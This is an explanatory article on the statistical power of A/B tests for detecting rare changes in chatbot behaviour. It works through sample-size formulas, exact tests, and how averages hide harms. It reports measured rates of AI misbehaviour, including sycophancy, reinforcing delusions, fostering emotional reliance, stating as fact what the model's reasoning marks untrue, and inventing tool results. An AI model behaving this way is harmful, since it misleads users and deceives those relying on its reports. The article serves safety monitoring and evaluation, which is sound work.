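# Statistical power of A/B tests to detect rare changes in chatbot behavior

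## What a chatbot A/B test compares, and how rare the behaviors are

An A/B test is a randomized experiment in which a company gives one group of users a changed version of a product, leaves another group on the current version, and compares the results. Chatbot makers run these tests before they replace a model, rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation), or alter a setting. They mostly want to know whether users prefer the new version, but they can also check whether the chatbot gives harmful advice or agrees with delusions more often. These behaviors are rare, often occurring in a few of every 100,000 replies, so a test large enough to measure user preference can be far too small to detect a change in how often they occur.

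A/B testing comes from randomized trials in medicine. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest technology companies run hundreds of A/B tests on millions of users every day. One reason is that developers are bad at predicting the effects of their own changes. At Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, about two-thirds of promising ideas failed to improve their target metric, according to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020). *DIAL* (2025) describes a similar result for chatbots, in which developers fine-tuned models to lower the rate of problems in conversations and the rate went up.

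### From a changed version to a decision

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports A/B tests of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. For each test, Microsoft drew a small random fraction of the eligible users of its VS Code editor and split them randomly and equally between groups, or arms. The control arm kept the model then in production, while the treatment arm got the candidate model, and Microsoft held everything else constant. The tests ran for five to 14 days, mostly at least a week, to limit the effect of the day of the week on the results.

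Because the assignment is random, heavy users, people in crisis and people who want help with a spreadsheet appear in both arms in about the same proportions. A difference between the arms that is too large to be chance must then come from the change. This holds only if the assignment worked, so companies check it. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test that was meant to split users evenly but put 821,588 in one arm and 815,482 in the other. An even split would produce a gap that large only about twice in a million tries, so the testing platform discards the entire result.

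A small test in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a paper on a conversational assistant, had 1,328 users in the control arm and 1,346 in the treatment arm. The rate of "hard escalation", one of two measures of replies framed as an escalation, fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true changes that fit the data reasonably well, ran from a fall of 4.1 percentage points to a fall of 0.9. The share of problems that users solved without help seemed to rise by 5.1 points, but the interval ran from −2 to +12, and the paper reports the gain as only directional. About 2,700 users were enough to detect the change in hard escalation, which had a rate of about one in 18 in the control arm, but too few to establish whether users solved more problems without help.

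The company should write down beforehand how it will act on the results. Microsoft names the metrics that a change is supposed to improve and the guardrail metrics that must not get worse. It accepts the change only if the intended improvement appears and no guardrail metric shows a statistically significant decline. It delays deployment when the results are too uncertain to rule out a decline.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests new ChatGPT models. A candidate model that has passed the safety checks goes to a small number of users, and the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. These are all aggregate metrics, averaged over all traffic, so a company that wants to learn about harmful advice has to add a separate count of it.

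### The statistical terms, in one example

Suppose a chatbot shows some bad behavior in 1% of conversations under the current version. This is the base rate, which must always be stated as a share of turns (single replies by the chatbot), conversations or users. A company puts 2,300 conversations in each arm, each from a different user, and labels them all without error. It should find about 23 cases in the control arm and, if the new version doubles the rate, about 46 in the treatment arm. The rate ratio, which is the rate under treatment divided by the rate under control, is then 2.

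Real counts scatter around these expectations, and two identical versions might easily give 19 cases and 28. As a rough rule, a gap is significant under the usual test when it is larger than twice the square root of the sum of the two counts. For 19 and 28 that threshold is about 14, so the gap of 9 is not significant. For 23 and 46 the threshold is about 17, so the gap of 23 is significant.

The significance level, α, is the chance that the test reports a difference when none exists. Most companies set it at 5%, and the rule of thumb above assumes that value. Kohavi and colleagues describe checking it with an A/A test, in which both arms receive the same version. Any significant difference is then a false alarm, which should occur in about 5% of A/A tests. If the rate is much higher or lower, something is wrong with the platform or the statistics.

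Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference is real. Even if the new version doubles the rate, the control arm may by chance have 27 cases and the treatment arm 38, and the test would miss the change. If the test in this example were repeated many times, about 80% of the repetitions would detect the change and 20% would miss it. Statisticians write the chance of a miss as β and the power as 1 − β.

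A test's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that it detects with the chosen power. Here, at 80% power, that is a rise from 1% to 2% of conversations. The test can also detect smaller changes, but less reliably. A rise from 1% to 1.5% would be significant in only about a third of such tests. *Online Controlled Experiments for Personalised e-Commerce Strategies* (2018) recommends using the minimum detectable effect after a test has ended to state what the test was able to find.

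### How rare the behaviors are

The behaviors that worry people most have base rates below 1%. The best-known public figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The estimates were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages for suicide, and 0.15% and 0.03% for heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The categories overlap because one person can show signs of several.

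Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is many people. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) estimated that, of the 800 million weekly users at the time, about 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning or intent and slightly under 600,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT has since passed one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the same shares, the numbers would now be above 1.5 million and 700,000.

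OpenAI warned that because these events are so rare, small differences in how they are measured can change its estimates substantially. Its two suicide figures, for example, use different definitions. The share of users counts people whose conversations include explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't show how many such messages a person sends.

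These percentages measure how common the users' situations are, not how often the chatbot replies badly. Someone who writes about suicide may get an excellent answer, and an A/B test of safety mainly has to measure how often the answer is bad. OpenAI published only relative changes in that rate. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% for mental health and for suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance (rate ratios of 0.35 and about 0.2). It did not publish the rates in ordinary traffic, which must be lower than the rates of the situations themselves. If one in ten replies (an invented figure) to the 0.01% of messages with signs of psychosis were bad, there would be one such bad reply per 100,000 messages.

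Measured rates of bad replies became public in 2026, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. They tested a way to forecast a new OpenAI model's behavior by having it answer logged conversations again. To get the true rates for checking the forecasts, they had a language model read samples of real ChatGPT conversations and label the last reply in each for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The samples came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The table gives five of the 20 rates, per 100,000 turns, for two successive models.

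| Behavior in the chatbot's reply | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 rate ÷ GPT-5.2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Unsafe assistance involving self-harm or suicide | 5.0 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 12.6 | 32.1 | 2.5 |
| Hateful content about protected groups | 17.8 | 39.0 | 2.2 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 | 1.2 |

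Even the most common behavior in the table appears in about one reply in 900. Across all 20 categories, GPT-5.4's rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 turns. The highest rate was for replies that present as fact something marked as untrue in the model's own reasoning. If one turn were labeled from each conversation in the earlier test, with 2,300 conversations per arm, the expected number of unsafe replies about self-harm would be 0.1 per arm at GPT-5.2's rate. Most such tests would find none, and doubling the rate would raise the expected count to 0.2.

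Williams and colleagues had much larger samples, about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4, but some of the rows are still based on very few bad replies. The self-harm rates correspond to roughly 10 bad replies from the older model and 26 from the newer one. Chance could easily produce both this apparent improvement and the apparent rise in replies that reinforce delusions. The increases in emotional reliance (about 25 cases against 225) and hateful content (about 36 against 273) are too large for chance to easily explain.

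The update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later, made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI gave no rate for this behavior, and a single rate would describe it poorly, because a reply can flatter a little or a lot and a shift in tone can affect very ordinary conversations. A company can instead have a classifier, an automated system that labels conversations, score every reply for flattery and compare the average scores of the two versions. Every conversation then provides some information, whereas nearly all conversations contribute a zero when a behavior occurs five times in 100,000 turns. OpenAI's A/B tests of the April update failed for a reason other than rarity. By OpenAI's account, they lacked the right signals to show sycophancy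 in enough detail.

### Why both arms must run at the same time

The table does not show the results of an A/B test. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026, and the GPT-5.4 conversations from March 12 to 26, 2026. The users and their topics may have changed over two months or so, so differences in the table can't be attributed to the models alone.

Williams and colleagues looked at how much such rates move when the model stays the same. They compared the variation from week to week within one model's deployment with the change from one deployment to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments. At the upper end the order reversed: above the 75th percentile, the changes that came with a new model were the larger ones. So a before-and-after comparison might still expose a very big jump, but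 a change of typical size would disappear in the ordinary movement of the rates. (GPT-5.4 is missing from the weekly series, because its data covered too little of its time in use.)

According to the paper, OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during a deployment, so some of the movement in the rates reflects changes to the product rather than in what users wrote. Some is probably also random variation from small counts. The sample for the original GPT-5 held about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or some 14,000 a week if they were evenly spread. At its rate of 5.6 unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000 turns, a typical week would contain fewer than one such reply, so the weekly rate would fluctuate even if nothing changed.

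A control arm that runs at the same time corrects for the drift, whatever its source, as long as the source affects both arms. Suppose an ugly news story doubles the rate of hateful replies, from 18 to 36 per 100,000 turns, in the week when a company tries a new model that is no worse than the old one. The rate is 36 in both arms that week, so the rate ratio is 1, whereas a comparison with the previous week would make the new model seem to have doubled the rate. An update to the system prompt similarly cancels out if the company applies it to both arms, although the test then compares a slightly different pair of versions from that day on.

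Companies that test customer support assistants rely on the same logic. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026), random assignment of customers exposed both groups to the same seasons and marketing campaigns and gave them a comparable mix of problems. The same pool of human operators handled escalations from both groups, and a comparison of the groups before the test found no material differences. Because Microsoft tested the new Copilot model in two phases with different control versions, dates and users, it declined to multiply the two effects into one overall figure.

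## How many conversations a test needs

The test in the earlier example needed 2,300 conversations per arm to detect a doubling from 1% to 2%. That number comes from a standard formula, which gives millions of conversations for behaviors as rare as those in the table of ChatGPT's rates. The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, which is roughly true if each comes from a different user, and that the classifier labels every one correctly. Real tests usually violate both assumptions and need more conversations than the formula gives.

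### The formula

Let p₁ be the behavior's rate in the control arm, p₂ its rate in the treatment arm, and n the number of conversations in each. A conversation either shows the behavior or doesn't, so a single label in the control arm has a variance of p₁(1 − p₁), and the measured rate over n conversations has a variance of p₁(1 − p₁)/n. The variances of two independent arms add up. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one, is therefore

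SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

The test reports a significant difference when the measured gap is larger than 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all tests would land below the threshold and miss it. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its middle. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors and solving for n gives

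n per arm ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84 before rounding. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295 and the denominator is 0.0001, so n is about 2,315.

The multiplier depends on how strict the company wants the test to be. Raising power from 80% to 90% increases it to 10.5, which makes the test a third larger. Lowering the significance level to 1% while keeping 80% power increases it to 11.7. A one-sided test, which looks only for a rise, has a multiplier of 6.2 and needs about a fifth fewer conversations. This is reasonable for a guardrail metric if the company accepts that the test can't show an improvement.

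### Events matter more than conversations

When a behavior is rare, 1 − p is so close to 1 that it can be dropped. Write the treatment rate as p₁(1 + r), where r is the relative rise: 1 for a doubling, 0.5 for a rise of 50%. The bracket becomes p₁(2 + r) and the denominator r²p₁². Multiplying n by p₁ then gives the number of cases that the control arm should contain:

expected cases in the control arm ≈ 7.85 × (2 + r) / r²

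To detect a doubling, a test needs about 24 expected cases in the control arm, whether the behavior occurs once in 100 conversations or once in 100,000. The base rate only determines how many conversations the company must collect to get those cases. *Power Tools for Epidemiologists*, a set of notes from Columbia University that draws on the statistician Gerald van Belle's rules of thumb, makes the same point about disease: the number of outcomes is crucial, not the number of people studied.

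| Base rate | Conversations per arm to detect a doubling | To detect a 50% rise | To detect a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,300 | 7,700 | 42,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 78,400 | 431,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 785,000 | 4.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 7.8 million | 43 million |
| *Expected cases in the control arm* | *24* | *79* | *432* |

Each step down the table requires ten times as many conversations. Moving to the right also raises the number, because halving the rise to be detected requires three to four times as many. Small rises can still matter. If one reply in 10,000 is bad, a 20% rise adds 20,000 bad replies per billion, and a company would need 4.3 million conversations per arm to have a good chance of detecting it.

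The formula also works for improvements. For a halving, r is −0.5 and the control arm needs about 47 cases. Van Belle rounds this up to 50 and calls it the Rule of 50. For a doubling, the formula gives 24 control cases, while two alternative formulas in the Columbia University notes give 23 and 25. The notes recommend treating all such results as ballpark figures.

Changes in common behaviors take far fewer conversations to detect. If a classifier finds flattery in 10% of conversations and the new version raises that to 11%, a relative rise of only 10%, the full formula gives about 14,750 conversations per arm. That is a sixteenth of what it takes to detect a doubling from one in 10,000. *The Low Base Rate Problem* (Miller, 2014) gives 14,313 for the same change, slightly fewer because Miller's calculator uses the control arm's rate for both arms when it sets the significance threshold. Miller,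 writing for websites that try to turn visitors into customers, warns that detecting a 10% relative rise takes 1,567 visitors per arm when half of them buy something and about 1.6 million when one in 1,000 does.

### The published rates

The next table applies this to real behaviors, using rates that Williams and colleagues measured in ChatGPT traffic. It gives the number of turns an A/B test would need to detect each change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with 80% power. The calculation treats the measured rates as exact and assumes one labeled turn per conversation.

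| Behavior in the chatbot's reply | Change per 100,000 turns | Turns needed per arm | Expected cases, control and treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe assistance involving self-harm or suicide | 5.0 to 3.7 | 4.0 million | 202 and 150 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 to 5.2 | 2.4 million | 83 and 123 |
| Praise or assistance for extremist causes | 0.8 to 4.6 | 290,000 | 2 and 14 |
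| Presenting as fact something the model's reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 to 322.3 | 155,000 | 415 and 499 |
| Hateful content about protected groups | 17.8 to 39.0 | 99,000 | 18 and 39 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 12.6 to 32.1 | 92,000 | 12 and 30 |
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 to 206.8 | 11,000 | 7 and 22 |

The size of the test depends on the relative change in a behavior's rate as well as how rare the behavior is. Presenting untrue things as fact is about 21 times as common as encouraging emotional reliance, but detecting its increase takes a larger test because its rate rose by only a fifth, while the rate of encouraging emotional reliance more than doubled.

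The self-harm row is discouraging because a company would have to label 8 million turns across the two arms to tell whether a new model had cut this rate by a quarter. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments combined. A small chatbot doesn't have enough traffic for such a test. A very large one does, but the company running it may not be willing to pay for a careful reading of all those conversations.

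### When there are no cases at all

Smaller tests will often find no cases of a rare behavior, but they can still put an upper bound on its rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent conversations contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance is 5% when np is about 3. So after n conversations without a case, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

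For a treatment arm of 2,300 conversations with no unsafe reply about self-harm, the limit is 3/2,300, or 130 per 100,000. That is 26 times the rate measured for GPT-5.2. The new version's rate could be 20 times GPT-5.2's, and finding no unsafe replies in the test would still be unremarkable. To lower the limit to 5 per 100,000, the company would need 60,000 conversations with no cases.

The limit is easy to misuse because it can be far above the true rate. In Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example, none of 167 patients had a reaction, which gives an upper limit of 1.8%, 12 times the known rate of 0.15%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use such a limit in later calculations to be cautious may make worse decisions. It recommends combining the data with what is already known about the rate. If a company has measured a rate of 5 per 100,000 for its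 current model, that is a far better starting guess for the next model than 130 per 100,000.

A zero in the control arm causes a different problem, because the rate ratio then has a denominator of zero. For their comparisons of rates, Williams and colleagues add half a case to every count and one conversation to every total. With this adjustment, zero cases in 200,000 conversations gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000. The ratio is then finite but depends heavily on the added half case.

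A company can use the same reasoning to work out how many conversations it must sample to find a kind of misbehavior that nobody has listed in advance. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect a new type if it appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, so each type could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. To meet that limit, a type needs an expected count of at least 20, which in a sample of 700,000 conversations is a rate of 2.9 per 100,000. They could not guarantee the 5% limit for rarer types.

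### Exact tests for small counts

The sample-size formula assumes that the difference between the arms follows a bell curve. The number of cases follows something close to a Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event occurs when it has many independent chances to occur. The two curves nearly coincide when the expected count is 50, but not when it is 2, because the count can't fall below zero, moves in whole steps, and is zero about 14% of the time.

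Peña (2012), in *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates*, simulated thousands of comparisons using a test based on the normal (bell-curve) approximation. When expected counts were low, the test's false-alarm rate was sometimes above the intended level and sometimes far below it, depending on the settings.

Exact tests avoid the approximation. The best known for two proportions is Fisher's exact test, which takes the total number of cases as given and calculates how likely they were to split so unevenly between the arms by chance. J. Przyborowski and H. Wilenski published a simpler version for rare events in 1940. If the arms are the same size and the versions don't differ, each case is equally likely to occur in either arm, like a coin flip. The p-value, the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the versions don't differ, then comes from the binomial distribution,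 which describes the number of heads in a series of flips. If the treatment arm has only 10% of the conversations, the calculation uses a 10% chance that each case falls there instead of 50%.

In Przyborowski and Wilenski's example, a sample of clover seed taken before shipping contained no seeds of dodder, a weed, and an equally large sample taken on arrival contained three. If the dodder rate was the same both times, each of the three seeds was equally likely to be in either sample. All three would then be in the same sample a quarter of the time, so the p-value is 0.25 and the buyer has no case against the seller.

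In the coin-flip version, five cases against none gives a p-value of 0.063, and six against none gives 0.031. So a test with equal arms and fewer than six cases in total cannot produce a significant result at the 5% level. If the control arm has one case, the treatment arm needs at least eight, and if the control arm has three, the treatment arm needs at least 12. If both arms produced unsafe self-harm replies at GPT-5.2's rate, 60,000 turns in each would yield six cases in total, on average.

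The rule of thumb from the earlier example, which compares the gap with twice the square root of the total, is unreliable here. Four cases against none is right at the rule's threshold, and the bell-curve calculation behind it gives a p-value of 0.046, but the coin-flip test gives 0.125.

Statisticians disagree about whether the coin-flip answer is the better one. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, say the coin-flip test is too cautious. Because cases come in whole numbers, its false-alarm rate is usually below the 5% allowed. With six cases the rate is 3.1%, and with five it is zero. They propose the E-test, which estimates the common rate from the data and adds up the probabilities of all pairs of counts at least as extreme as the observed pair. For the dodder seeds, the E-test gives a p-value of 0.088, compared with 0.25 from the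 coin-flip test. In their calculations, the E-test always had more power, and its false-alarm rate rarely exceeded the stated level, and then only slightly.

The practical difference is small once a test has a reasonable number of cases. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson computed exact sample sizes for one-sided tests at the 5% level with 80% power. For a 50% rise, the coin-flip test needed about 66 expected control cases and the E-test 62. The formula, with its one-sided multiplier of 6.2, also gives 62. For a sevenfold rise, where the control arm expects only one or two cases, the coin-flip test needed four units of observation and the E-test three, while the formula gives 2.7. The formula is therefore good enough for planning most tests, but a company should add a margin when it expects only a handful of cases, and analyze the result with an exact test. The E-test's extra power is attractive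 for a guardrail metric, where missing a harm is usually worse than a false alarm. The company should pick the test before it sees the counts, because four cases against none is significant under the E-test but not under the coin-flip test.

### A small treatment arm beside a large control arm

Companies often give a new version to only a small share of users, because it might be worse. This limits the harm, but it also limits what the test can detect, since the uncertainty comes mostly from the arm with fewer cases. If the control arm is k times as large as the treatment arm, the rare-event formula becomes

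n in the treatment arm ≈ 7.85 × (1 + r + 1/k) / (r²p₁)

To detect a doubling from one in 10,000, a test with equal arms needs 235,000 conversations in each, or 471,000 in total. If the treatment arm gets 10% of the traffic, it needs 166,000 conversations and the control arm needs 1.5 million. At 1% of the traffic, the treatment arm needs 158,000 and the control arm almost 16 million. Even with an unlimited control arm, the treatment arm would need 157,000. The company can therefore reduce the number of users it exposes by at most a third compared with an even split, and a control arm four times as large as the treatment arm achieves three-quarters of that reduction. Van Belle similarly advises epidemiologists that going beyond four or five controls per case adds little.

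If the total is fixed at 471,000 conversations, splitting them 10 to 90 instead of evenly cuts the power from 80% to about 32%.

A better way to limit exposure is to draw a small fraction of users and divide them equally, as Microsoft did in its Copilot tests. Users outside the test keep the old version, and the company doesn't label more control conversations than it needs. A larger control arm is still worth having if the company labels those conversations anyway, since they then add almost no cost.

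Very unequal arms also make the bell-curve test unreliable, and adding control traffic doesn't fix this. Suppose the two versions are identical, the treatment arm has 1% of the conversations, and the control arm has 50 cases. The treatment arm should then have about half a case on average, and about 60% of the time it will have none. If the test estimates each arm's variance from its own cases, as the sample-size formula does, the empty arm's variance is zero and the result is a highly significant improvement, seven standard errors from zero. An exact test correctly shows no significant difference, because each of the 50 cases had a 99% chance of landing in the control arm.

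### Why weak tests exaggerate

When a test that is too small finds a significant difference, it usually overstates the true one. With a small sample, only a large measured difference can pass the threshold for significance, so the tests that pass are mostly those in which chance has inflated the true difference. A company therefore can't assume that an effect must be large and real because a small test detected it.

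Suppose the base rate is one in 10,000, each arm has 50,000 conversations, and the new version doubles the rate. The expected counts are five in the control arm and ten in the treatment arm. If the control arm has five cases, the coin-flip test detects a difference only if the treatment arm has at least 15, three times the control count. Over all possible counts, the test detects the doubling about 18% of the time.

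In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call a significant result's overestimate of the true effect a Type M (magnitude) error. They measure it with an exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power, but it becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%. Below about 10%, a significant result can also point in the wrong direction, which is called a Type S (sign) error.

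Their main example is a study of 2,972 people which reported that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and other parents 48%. This difference of eight percentage points was statistically significant, but with a standard error of 3.3 points, any difference under 6.5 points would not have been. Earlier research on birth ratios had made a true difference of even one point implausible. If the true difference had been one point, a significant result would have overstated it eightfold on average and had the wrong sign 19% of the time. The sample was far too small for such an effect, though not small by the standards of psychology. A few thousand chatbot conversations are also far too few when the behavior occurs five times in 100,000.

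The exaggeration ratio can't be used to correct an estimate after the fact because it depends on the unknown true effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014) recommend calculating it both before and after data collection, using a plausible effect from outside the study. Lakens (2025) notes in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* that Gelman has since described these calculations as mainly rhetorical and not a method he would use in practice. This doesn't change the arithmetic of the selection effect. To find out how much worse a version is, a company can run a second test on new users and estimate the change from that test alone, whether or not the result is significant.

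If the first test exaggerates the effect, a second test sized from that estimate will be too small. If the company plans for the apparent tripling, the formula gives about eight expected control cases, or 78,500 conversations per arm. Detecting the actual doubling requires 235,000 per arm. A test with 78,500 per arm would miss the doubling nearly two times out of three, and the company might conclude that the first result was a false alarm.

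## Why overall metrics can stay flat while a minority of conversations change

The calculations so far assume that a company counts the bad replies themselves. Companies more often watch aggregate metrics, such as the thumbs-up rate or the share of users who come back the next day. These can stay flat, or even improve, while some conversations get much worse. The affected conversations may be too few to move the average (dilution), or other conversations may improve enough to make up for them (cancellation). Users may also like the harmful replies and rate them highly, or the company may not be measuring anything that the behavior affects. A larger test helps only with dilution, so a company should work out which of these has happened before running one.

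### Dilution

Suppose a new version changes a metric by d in a share s of conversations and does not affect the rest. The average over all conversations then changes by s × d. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) calls this treatment effect dilution, in which users the change does not reach contribute zero to its measured effect.

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of a chatbot's conversations. A new version makes 0.1% of conversations harmful, and the thumbs-up rate in those falls by 30 points, to 50%. The overall rate falls by 0.001 × 30 = 0.03 points, from 80% to 79.97%. By the sample-size formula, detecting that fall with 80% power takes about 28 million rated conversations per arm. If users rated one conversation in 100 (an invented figure), each arm would need 2.8 billion conversations in total.

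Counting the harmful conversations directly takes fewer than 10,000 conversations per arm. If the old version never produces them, six cases in the treatment arm against none in the control arm are significant under the coin-flip test. With 7,900 conversations per arm, the treatment arm has an 80% chance of containing at least six. If the old version already causes the harm in 0.1% of conversations and the new one doubles that, detecting the increase by counting takes 23,500 conversations per arm. The thumbs-up rate still falls by 0.03 points, and detecting that drop still takes about 28 million.

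The gap comes from the 99.9% of conversations that the change doesn't affect. Users in those conversations still give a thumbs-down one time in five, and this random variation makes up nearly all the noise in the average. In a count of harmful conversations, the unaffected ones are all zeros and add no noise. If the affected share falls by a factor of ten, detecting the change by counting harmful conversations takes ten times as many conversations, but detecting it from the thumbs-up rate takes 100 times as many. The table assumes that the old version never causes the harm and that a classifier finds every case.

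| Share of conversations that turn harmful | Fall in the overall thumbs-up rate | Rated conversations per arm to detect the fall | Conversations per arm to detect the harm by counting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 points | 2,900 | 80 |
| 1% | 0.3 points | 281,000 | 790 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 points | 28 million | 7,900 |
| 0.01% | 0.003 points | 2.8 billion | 79,000 |

A median is even less sensitive than an average, because it barely moves when a few values become extreme. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a July 2026 public statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux. He said that before the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, the team had focused on average and median usage and had missed a long tail of cases with substantially higher usage.

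One remedy is to exclude conversations that the change could not have affected. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) describes analyzing only the cases where the two versions' outputs differ, although finding all of them takes a lot of resources. This method doesn't directly apply to chatbots because two versions of a model rarely write the same reply word for word, even when both replies are equally good.

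Anthropic had this problem in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming assistant. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a series of user complaints to three changes. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the assistant forgetful and repetitive: after a session had been idle for more than an hour, the assistant lost its earlier reasoning on every later turn. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep replies short, which hurt the quality of the code. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

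Dilution fits the bug best, because the bug had no effect on sessions that never sat idle for an hour. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the slices, so outsiders can't work out s × d. Dilution wasn't the whole problem, because Anthropic's evaluations also failed to reproduce the complaints at first, and more user feedback would not have fixed the evaluations. The instruction to keep replies short had passed several weeks of internal testing, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop only when Anthropic ran a broader set.

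### Cancellation

A large enough sample will reveal a diluted effect, but not one that an opposite effect cancels. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's conversations are about personal problems, and a new version lowers their thumbs-up rate by 4.5 percentage points while raising the rate in all other conversations by 0.5 points. The overall change is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0, so the overall rate would not reveal either change at any sample size.

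When very few conversations are harmed, almost any improvement in the rest cancels the loss. If 0.1% of conversations turn harmful, as in the earlier example, a rise of 0.03 points in the thumbs-up rate of the other 99.9% is enough. Companies usually test a new version because they expect it to be better. If the rate in the other conversations rose by one point, the overall rate would still rise by 0.97 points, and the test would look like a clear success.

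Model updates produce gains and losses together. Xu and Wu put 900 benchmark questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate differed by at least 20 percentage points between two models and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. For every pair of models, on each of three benchmarks, some questions got reliably better and others worse. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, while 11.3% of the prompts improved and 8.3% got worse. When they randomly shuffled which model had given which answer, the same procedure found almost no changes, so chance doesn't explain the pattern.

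The shares are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks for having many questions that the models answer correctly only some of the time. They left out several well-known benchmarks where most results were consistently right or wrong.

Changing a prompt can have a similar effect. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had one model rewrite another's prompt and compared the answers before and after. On 49 questions about legal evidence, GPT-4o-mini got one fewer right with the new prompt, because it newly got eight right and nine wrong. This evidence is weaker, because Mitra and Mahmud judged each question by a single answer, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on small open models in which comparing single answers missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25%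 of the unchanged questions.

An A/B test can't count reversals like these, because each conversation takes place under only one version and nobody sees how it would have gone under the other. The company can only compare groups of conversations, so it has to find groups in which most of the effects are in the same direction.

### Metrics that improve with the harm

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) found that users often give harmful conversations good ratings, whereas the examples so far assumed that they give bad ones. The researchers, from Anthropic and two outside institutions, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or with actions that conflict with their values. They call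 this disempowerment potential because they usually can't tell from a transcript whether the harm took place.

A small model first removed conversations in which harm was unlikely, such as purely technical work, and those with malicious users. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of harm. A conversation is rated severe for false beliefs if, for example, Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. Severe cases were most common for false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the severe rates as about one in 1,300 for false beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at one in 50 to one in 70.

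Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for that harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

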